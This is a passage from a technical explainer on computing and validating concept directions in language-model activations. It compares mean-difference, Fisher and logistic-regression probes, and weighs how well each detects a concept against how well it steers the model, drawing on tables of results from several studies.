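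An average also gives more weight to pairs whose activations differ a lot. For example, if one pair has the difference (10, 0) and another has (0, 1), the average is (5, 0.5), which mostly reflects the first pair. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, scale each difference to length 1 before adding them up, which gives (1, 1) here. They prove that the sum gives the most likely direction if the scaled differences scatter evenly around the true one, like a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. Whether scaling is an improvement depends on why the first pair differed so much, since it may be a clearer example of the concept.

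Another family of methods looks for the direction in which the paired differences vary most, their first principal component. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives the usual steps. Subtract the average difference d̄ from each paired difference dᵢ, then find the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

The first step is odd because it subtracts the mean difference, d̄. If the concept shifted every pair by the same amount, this would remove it completely and leave only noise. The method therefore assumes that pairs vary in how strongly they express the concept, and that this variation is larger than any other. Randomly swapping the order of the texts within pairs avoids the problem, because the differences then point both ways and average to nearly zero. A principal component also has no natural sign, so researchers need labelled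 examples to decide which end means "more". The same work cites reports that the mean difference often recovers directions better, despite its simplicity.

### When some of the numbers are noisier than others

The mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each group. An example with two numbers per activation shows what this can cost.

Suppose that activations average (0, 0) on texts without the concept and (2, 1) on texts with it. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves. The first has a variance of 4, perhaps because it also depends on the topic, and the second has a variance of only 0.25.

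For bell curves of equal width,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where the gap is the distance between the groups' average scores, the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The mean difference is (2, 1). Projecting onto it gives average scores of 0 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The variance of the scores is 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25, so the standard deviation is 4.03. The AUROC is Φ(0.88), or about 0.81.

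This direction gives the first number twice the weight of the second, although the first is far noisier. Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for the noise:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies within the groups and how the numbers vary together. When the numbers vary independently, as here, the formula divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The gap is again 5, but the variance falls to 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5. The AUROC is Φ(1.58), or about 0.94.

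The cosine similarity between the two directions is 5 / (√5 × √16.25), or about 0.55. They are 56 degrees apart, although both come from the same texts, layer and labels.

| Method | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component of centred differences, unrelated pairs | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | (2, 1) | 0.81 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.5, 4) | 0.94 |

The principal component does worst here because every pair has the same expected shift, so subtracting the average difference leaves only noise.

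Fisher's formula assumes that both groups have the same covariance. If both groups are also normally distributed, no other direction separates them better. The formula gives the same direction as the mean difference when the noise is independent across entries and has the same variance in each. Σ is hard to estimate because it has many entries, over eight million distinct ones for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations each contain 4,096 numbers. If there are fewer texts than numbers per activation, the estimated Σ has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it first.

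Logistic regression avoids estimating Σ. It models the probability that a text contains the concept as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the activation, and a computer searches for the w and b that make the actual labels most likely. The vector w is the direction. The method assumes only that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line along w. In the example above it would converge on Fisher's direction, given enough texts.

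"Enough" is a demanding condition. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 4,000 texts, even if someone labelled them by flipping a coin. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test on new texts, but texts from the same source may not reveal the problem. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning invented facts, in answers to questions. They then applied the directions to a more general set of hallucinations:

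| Method, best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on answers | Accuracy on general set |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| An earlier method based on principal components | 77.3% | 80.1% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate of the three methods on the original task and the least accurate on the new one. Its 71% accuracy is unimpressive, since another detector in the comparison reached 67% while catching almost no hallucinations.

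Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to build a probe for the emotion a character has throughout a conversation, even when the character is hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a logistic regression on dialogues covering 15 emotions. Its classifications were correct 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotion. The team suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues and did not consider it a success.

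There are many other formulas. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists nine, including one that uses a geometric median instead of the average so that a few unusual texts have less influence. For a new concept with a few hundred matched examples, the mean difference is a sensible place to start because it has no weights to overfit, although it may be an inefficient detector.

### The recipe for Claude's emotion vectors

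Sofroniew and colleagues published a method in April 2026 that combines several of these steps, and other researchers have since used it on other models.

1. The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories of about a paragraph in which a character experiences a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 171 × 100 × 12 = 205,200 in all. The team read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the emotion was there.
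3. They ran the stories through the same model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
5. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of those activations. They kept the top components, as many as it took to explain half the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector.

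If p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral components, each of length 1, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

The team removed the directions in which neutral transcripts vary most because scores along the raw emotion vectors sometimes changed with properties of a text unrelated to emotion. Neutral transcripts contain little emotion by design, so these directions probably represent something else, and an emotion vector that partly aligns with one of them will pick up that variation.

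In the two-number example, neutral texts would presumably vary mostly in the first number. Removing that component from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), whose AUROC is about 0.92, close to Fisher's 0.94. Deleting the noisiest few components is a rough version of Fisher's correction, which scales down every component in proportion to its noise. It avoids inverting a huge matrix, but it also discards any information about the emotion in those components, like the 2 in this example.

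The step seems useful but not essential. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it smoothed out some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their qualitative findings also held for the raw vectors. When Hollowell repeated the recipe on Gemma 2 27B with 500 neutral dialogues, the step removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

Scherbakov and colleagues object that this correction cannot remove every confound. Claude wrote the stories for each emotion independently, so they may differ in style or plot as well as in emotion, and neutral transcripts may not vary in those ways at all. The objection is stronger for plot than for subject matter, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. Stories about terror probably still contain more running than stories about nostalgia, and neutral conversations with an assistant contain hardly any.

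### How many examples are enough

The number of stories needed depends on whether the aim is to detect a concept or to estimate its direction precisely. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from different numbers of Feature Stories. They tested detection by scoring each direction on new stories, and precision by comparing directions computed from separate samples. The ranges cover the medians for three models.

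| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

The last row compares two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side. Directions computed from eight stories already worked well as probes, but two such directions for the same concept were over 60 degrees apart.

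This is roughly what statistics would predict. Each computed direction is the true difference d plus an error e. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors of two separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to d, so the cosine between the two directions is about

|d|² / (|d|² + |e|²)

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a mean difference is inversely proportional to the number of randomly drawn examples, n. So |e|² should fall as 1/n, and the cosine should be 1 / (1 + k/n) for some constant k. The values for eight stories give a k between 9 and 12.5, which predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, matching the team's measurements. For 500 stories, the formula predicts about 0.98, somewhat less than the measured 0.994. The measured value is probably higher because the last comparison kept matched stories together,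 which cancels more of the noise.

A direction that is mostly error can still classify well when the groups are far apart, because many different directions will separate them. Suppose that the noise is equal in every direction and the groups are four standard deviations apart. The ideal direction has an AUROC of 0.998. A direction computed from eight stories might have a cosine of about 0.65 with the ideal. Along that direction the gap shrinks to 2.6 standard deviations, but the AUROC is still 0.97.

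A high AUROC therefore does not show that the direction would stay much the same if more examples were added. This matters most when researchers compare directions. Two directions for "honesty", each computed from a different set of eight stories, would have a cosine no higher than 0.43, so a cosine of 0.43 between "honesty" and "candour" directions computed from eight stories each does not show that the model treats them as different concepts. Before interpreting a cosine between two concepts, researchers should split each concept's examples in half, compute a direction from each half, and check how well the two directions agree.

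More examples remove only sampling error, so they would not eliminate the difference between the two story generators' directions, which arises because the generators consistently write differently. Braun similarly found that seven ways of wording the training prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions steered the model about equally well.

Some concepts need many more examples than others. In all three models, the slowest 5% of pairs to settle included truthfulness and lying, egoism and altruism, loyalty and betrayal, and goal alignment and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations). These are among the concepts that safety researchers care about most. Pairs settled slowly when their two sets of stories used similar words. For example, a story about a liar and a story about an honest person may contain nearly the same words.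 Word frequencies alone were enough to distinguish the slowest pairs from the fastest almost perfectly. A trial with eight stories per side gives a fair idea of which pairs will be slow.

Small samples also make a mean difference too long, because the error adds to its length. By the formula above, error makes up more than half the squared length of a typical direction computed from eight stories. This probably explains why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw difference between the groups shrank with more examples even though steering improved. A long vector from a few examples is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the concept strongly.

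### Combining several layers

Choosing a single layer discards the information in the others. Henry found that the separation between groups usually peaked in more than one region of layers, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. A detector that reads several layers might therefore do better.

Beaglehole and colleagues built a predictor in two stages. They first computed a direction at every layer and projected the last token's activation onto each, which gave a short list of scores for each text. With one direction per layer, a 32-layer model gives 32 scores. They then trained the final predictor on those scores to learn which layers to rely on.

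For the directions they tried linear and logistic regression and also a recursive feature machine, which starts from a non-linear predictor f. The method measures how the output of f changes with small changes to each training activation, and collects the results in a matrix:

M = average over the training texts of ∇f(a) ∇f(a)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(a) points in the direction that raises the predictor's output fastest, so the top eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the output is most sensitive to changes in the activations. The method uses M to redefine distances between activations, fits f again and repeats. Unlike the mean difference, it can return several directions for one concept. It assumes that these few directions contain most of the relevant information, but not that the concept increases steadily along any of them.

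The table compares the best single-layer probe with the best combination on Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are true targets with the share of target texts that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | Best single layer | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| FAVA (hallucinated passages) | 0.614 | 0.652 |
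| HaluEval-Wild (questions likely to cause hallucinations) | 0.674 | 0.650 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.887 | 0.890 |

Only ToxicChat shows a large gain. The changes on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are within the margin of error, and the results on AgentHarm and TruthGen barely change. The comparison also slightly favours the combinations, because it uses the best of five combinations but the best of only three single-layer probes. Combining layers is probably worth trying for a monitor that only needs to raise an alarm. It is less suitable for studying the concept itself, because it produces a set of directions from different layers and a rule for weighting them, which can't be compared with another concept using a single cosine.

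## Why the best detector of a concept is not the best way to change it

In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the Fisher discriminant detected the concept better than the mean difference did, but adding the Fisher direction to activations isn't necessarily the better way to steer. A detector only has to separate texts with the concept from texts without it, which it can do partly by cancelling out other variation, whereas a steering vector has to move an activation to where it would be if the concept were present.

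Garg and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two features, "cat" and "happy". Each feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature from the activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cats add (1, 0) and happiness adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe along (1, 0) would be a poor cat detector, because a happy text without cats would score 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives cats a score of 1 and happiness a score of 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so it detects cats perfectly whether or not the text is happy.

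Adding this perfect detector, (1, −0.75), to an activation makes the text more about cats but also much less happy, because the vector equals 1.56 times the cat direction (1, 0) minus 0.94 times the happiness direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) would have changed only how much the text is about cats.

### From the detector back to the mean difference

The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), has an exact relation to the mean difference, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use to explain why the two might suit different purposes. Let C be the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both groups pooled, and let p be the share of texts with the concept. Writing d for the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋,

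C w = (1 + p(1 − p) × dᵀΣ⁻¹d) × d

The bracket is a positive number, so multiplying the detector by the covariance gives a vector that points in the same direction as the mean difference. In the earlier example, with two groups of equal size, this multiplication turns (0.5, 4) into (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.25 times the mean difference (2, 1).

This works because C is the sum of two parts. The first is Σ, the variation within the groups, and multiplying by it undoes Fisher's correction. The second is the variation due to the difference between the groups' averages, and multiplying any vector by it gives a multiple of d.

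Each entry of the product C w measures how much the corresponding entry of the activation varies together with the detector's score. Among real texts, a higher score therefore tends to go with a shift along the mean difference. Moving the activation along the detector's direction also raises the score, but through a combination of changes that texts seldom produce. This is a reason to expect the mean difference to steer better, but not a proof, because the identity describes only how activations vary, not what later layers do with them.

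### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues prove a link between detecting and steering that does take the model's output into account, though only at the last step of the computation. There the model has a final vector h for the text so far, and one output vector g for each word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to e^(h · g). If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds of "queen" is

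h · (g_queen − g_king)

The difference between the two output vectors therefore detects gender. Park and colleagues assume that other such pairs, like "man" and "woman", differ along the same direction, m.

Adding the steering direction, s, to h should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. So s must have a positive projection onto the gender detector and zero projection onto the detector for every concept causally separable from gender. The gender detector, m, need not meet both conditions, for the same reason that the cat detector above worked poorly as a steering direction.

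A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the detectors of all separable concepts perpendicular to one another. With angles measured like this, m and s represent the same direction. In ordinary coordinates a matrix converts one into the other, and in its simplest form the conversion is

s = Cov(g)⁻¹ m

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary.

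This formula rests on strong assumptions. Each concept must have two values, and a single output word must determine which one applies. There must be as many mutually separable concepts as the vector has entries, which is thousands. Separable concepts must also be statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even then, the theory leaves one scaling factor per dimension undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience.

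The formula only superficially resembles Fisher's with the roles reversed. It does use an inverse covariance to turn the detector into the steering direction, but this covariance describes output words, whereas Fisher's describes the activations of texts. A fitted probe can also differ from m. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to use French as a clue, but m would not include that clue because m comes from pairs of words in the same language.

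Whether detection and steering also favour different directions in the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover, is a question for experiments.

### Between the detector and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions that starts near Fisher's and ends at the mean difference:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), scaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ has almost no effect and the result is essentially the mean difference, while a smaller λ corrects more for noise. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry within the groups, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

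They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at one layer each, a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely of the wrong answers. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews. They gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", steered it, and measured the change in the odds of positive words, such as "great", over negative ones.

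A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so a fair comparison has to hold something constant. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = Σ p₀(t) × ln(p₀(t) / p₁(t))

where p₀(t) and p₁(t) are the probabilities of next token t without and with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. They averaged K over the sentences. If steering changes nothing, K is 0. If it shifts two equally likely tokens to 53% and 47%, K is about 0.0018. The side effects they allowed were of this size, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept.

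In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which in all six was closer to the mean difference than the best λ for detection.

The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The first number in each pair comes from the main experiment and the second from a control with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker used half of the held-out data to choose the best λ for steering and the other half to measure its effect.

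| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, main experiment | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
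| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect in the main experiment. The result seemed to be different for sentiment, where the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better.

Much of this difference arose because the sentiment directions were computed from longer texts than the steering prompts. In the main experiment, the directions came from up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only its first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, sentiment behaved more like truthfulness. The direction at τ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and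 shrank to 31% in Qwen.

With matched texts, steering still peaked nearer the mean difference than detection did in all six cases, but the mean difference did not always steer best. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ steered 30% better than the mean difference in the control. The control had removed an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. The mean difference is a good default for steering, but an intermediate direction is worth trying.

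Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that a push changes the concept only through its component along the mean difference. A direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is then its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much larger the push can be for the same side effect. At λ = τ, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. For truthfulness in Qwen, the predicted effect was 33% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured effect was 25%. Over the whole range of directions, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or more in every case.

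The prediction was consistently too low for Gemma, whose mean-difference vector is unusual. As a probe, the vector had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it still changed the output. According to Sadeghi and Becker, a large part of the vector neither detects the concept nor steers it.

The comparison also covered ten depths in each model. Steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had no effect. This is fairly convincing evidence that the best directions for detection and steering differ for truthfulness and sentiment, but these are only two concepts. Steering can also raise the relative likelihood of the correct answer without changing which answer the model gives.

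### Layers where a concept is detectable but steering fails

Detection and steering can also work best at different layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied facts and patterns that a single word completes, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with the mean difference at early layers had no effect.

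Billa found a better predictor of where steering works by applying the model's output matrix to the activations of earlier layers. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. For all five types of task, the correct word never ranked first in layers 0 to 15 and began to rank first at around layers 18 to 24. Steering worked in the layers where the logit lens produced the correct word. For example, a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of vector at layer 13, in the middle of the model, had no effect.

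Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation is trivial, because steering never worked for concepts that the lens never detected. Without those concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it was still 0.84 or more in the larger ones. The method can also fail to account for simple obstacles to steering. For example, a gender vector correctly favoured "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, which left less room to raise it.

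Steering sometimes works better in earlier layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering for truthfulness had its strongest effect near or before the middle of each model and almost none in the upper layers of Llama and Gemma. Their results probably differ from Billa's because Billa's tasks need one particular word, which late steering can supply directly. No single word makes an answer true, so steering for truthfulness probably needs later layers to carry its effects through to the answer.

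### Emotions and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude's emotion vectors influence its preferences or merely accompany them. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked Claude which activity it would prefer and compared the scores it gave to the answers A and B. They used these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each activity. The rating was 2465 for being trusted, 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping with the fraud.

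They then asked Claude about each activity separately and scored the words describing it along every emotion vector. Activities with higher "blissful" scores tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" scores tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

For the causal test, they split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector to the activations on the words describing activities in only one half, then repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If a steered and an unsteered activity had started with equal ratings, the steered one would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

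The team did this for 35 emotions. The more closely an emotion's scores had correlated with the ratings, the further steering moved the ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. Detection and steering therefore agreed well. This is compatible with the results for truthfulness, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotions with one another, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept. The emotion vectors are also mean differences with some of the noisiest components removed, so they may resemble the intermediate directions that steered well for sentiment.

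The experiment is good evidence that the vectors influence the choices Claude reports, but weaker evidence that each emotion has its own effect. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ mainly in that one is pleasant and the other isn't, so a single scale of pleasantness could produce much of the correlation of 0.85. The added vectors were also large, at half the average length of an activation.

### Why the same vector fails on some inputs

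Steering can work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean differences for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions and used them to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but for about a third of the test questions it made that answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

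More examples would not have solved the problem. Braun found that for most of the behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity of over 0.95 with one computed from 500. Some of the vectors were still unreliable even though they had largely stopped changing as more pairs were added.

A better explanation is that steering adds the same vector to every input, although the inputs may need different ones. Each training question gives a difference between the activation with the intended answer and the activation with the other answer. The average of these differences is a good substitute for any of them when they point in similar directions, but when they point in very different directions, they largely cancel, and the average may be a poor substitute for most of them.

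Braun measured the cancellation by dividing the typical length of the individual differences by the length of their average. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. If the individual differences all have about the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio. That is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours (a typical angle of about 60 degrees) and less than 0.25 for the least steerable (over 75 degrees).

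Braun and colleagues found that this average cosine predicted both the size of the steering effect and the share of questions on which steering backfired. They found the same for the separation of the two groups along the mean difference, measured as the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. It measures steerability as how fast a model's preference for the intended answer rises with steering strength. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio equal to half the square of S, the score Henry used to choose layers. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. The average cosine predicted steerability almost as well.

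To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. The ratio was only weakly related to how many other features were active (−0.33), and not at all to how much the features overlapped. It may therefore predict steering because it indicates whether the mean difference is close to the true direction. But nobody knows the true directions in a real model, and the evidence from real models is only correlational.

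High accuracy from a fitted classifier is much less informative than separation along the mean difference, which isn't fitted to separate the groups. Braun also projected activations onto Fisher's direction and found that even a poorly steerable behaviour separated completely. This is weak evidence of detection without control, because he fitted the direction to the same 1,000 activations that he then projected. With so few activations, the direction would probably have separated them under any labels.

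All these measures show which behaviours are likely to steer well, but not which inputs are exceptions. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Fan and colleagues try to predict whether steering will succeed for each combination of prompt, concept and steering strength, using activations from the start of the model's reply.

The model's confidence in its answer varies between inputs. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and sampled five more answers to each question. They called an error confident if the model repeated it in at least four of the five, and uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two, provided that none of the answers was correct. They then steered the models along a mean-difference direction for "unknown".

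| Model | Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" | Confident errors that became "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 points | +5 points |
| Qwen | +30 points | +4 points |
| Gemma | +18 points | +2 points |

A random direction with the same side effect raised the share for uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the vector did more than disturb the model. But stronger pushes in random directions also changed uncertain answers far more often than confident ones. Testing the vector only on questions where the model is uncertain would therefore overestimate how well it works in general.

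## Testing whether a direction measures the intended concept

A direction can detect a concept accurately, and even steer a model towards it, while partly measuring something else. Psychologists have had the same problem for much longer, because they cannot measure openness or intelligence directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and a questionnaire has construct validity if its scores reflect the intended construct.

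In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) traces construct validity to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and describes two kinds of evidence for it. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct. For example, a language model that does well on one mathematics test should do well on another. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs than between measures of the same one. If mathematics scores correlated with history scores as strongly as with each other, the mathematics tests would be measuring something more general, such as how good the model is at taking tests.

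A high AUROC is convergent evidence that a direction measures the intended concept, because the direction's scores agree with the labels, which are another measure of that concept. Even a perfect AUROC does not provide discriminant evidence, which would show that the scores stay the same when some other property changes.

### A perfect score that depends on the wrong thing

Klein (2026) explains why in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, using two simple scores. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and define N the same way for a nuisance attribute. In a restaurant review, T might be whether the customer liked the service and N whether they liked the food.

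| Service | Food | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. If food and service vary independently, the two scores correlate at 0.89. But changing the food moves only the second score, by half as much as changing the service does.

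The dependence can be much worse if the two properties usually go together. Take the score T + 1.5N, which gives food more weight than service, and suppose that food and service agree in 90% of good-service reviews and 90% of bad-service reviews. The score ranks a pair wrongly only when a review with good service and bad food is paired with one with bad service and good food. This happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, so the overall AUROC is 0.99, but it is 0 on the reviews where food and service disagree.

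### Editing only the nuisance

Klein looked for this problem in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and each of four combinations of target and nuisance, he computed 70 probes from seven layers, using the mean difference, logistic regression with various penalties, and partial least squares. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts.

He then scored texts before and after an edit that changed only the nuisance. People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. He used two language models to filter out edits that seemed to change anything important besides the nuisance. The table gives the average shift in score as a share of the gap between the two target classes, so a shift of 1 would be as large as the effect of changing the target. Each range covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a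 margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Example of an edit | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | Rewriting what the review says about the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Swapping pronouns and first names | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
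| Negative product review | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, rewriting only the food part of a review moved the "service" score more than halfway to the other class, although the best AUROC there, 0.966, would normally count as a success. In the biographies, where nearly all the probes were equally accurate, some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect (median shift 0.01 to 0.06).

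Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably reduce sensitivity to the nuisance. The rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Editing only the target does not reveal this sensitivity either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded about as much as they should when someone rewrote the service part of a review (0.84 to 1.19 of the gap), but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

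Most of the systematic sensitivity came from the training texts. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether the review is negative (66%) or positive (68%), so first-person wording doesn't indicate the opinion. When Klein selected training reviews in which first-person wording was correlated with opinion, the probes came to depend on it more than on negation, even though negation is normally more common in negative reviews.

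The judges accepted only 41% of the food edits, and their agreement with each other was poor to moderate. Two other language models rated 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong, for example because they changed the strength of the opinion. But human labels, which were available for food and service, supported 94% of the edits that the judges had accepted. The ranking of the probes by sensitivity was much the same with and without the filter, so the main finding doesn't depend on the judges.

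### Making a probe less sensitive to a nuisance

The most direct remedy is to train on equal numbers of all four combinations of target and nuisance. For the biographies and product reviews, this reduced the average shift of the near-best probes to at most 0.08 in either direction. This balancing requires labels for the nuisance and enough examples of the rare combinations, such as male nurses, who made up 9% of the nurses in the biographies.

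Balancing worked less well for the restaurant reviews. On Qwen, average shifts of up to 0.28 remained, and these averages partly hide the changes in individual scores, which still moved in both directions. One reason is that the directions for food and service sentiment overlap in the models, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. The best AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.966 for the unbalanced data. Part of this drop probably occurred because food sentiment no longer helps predict service sentiment in a balanced test set.

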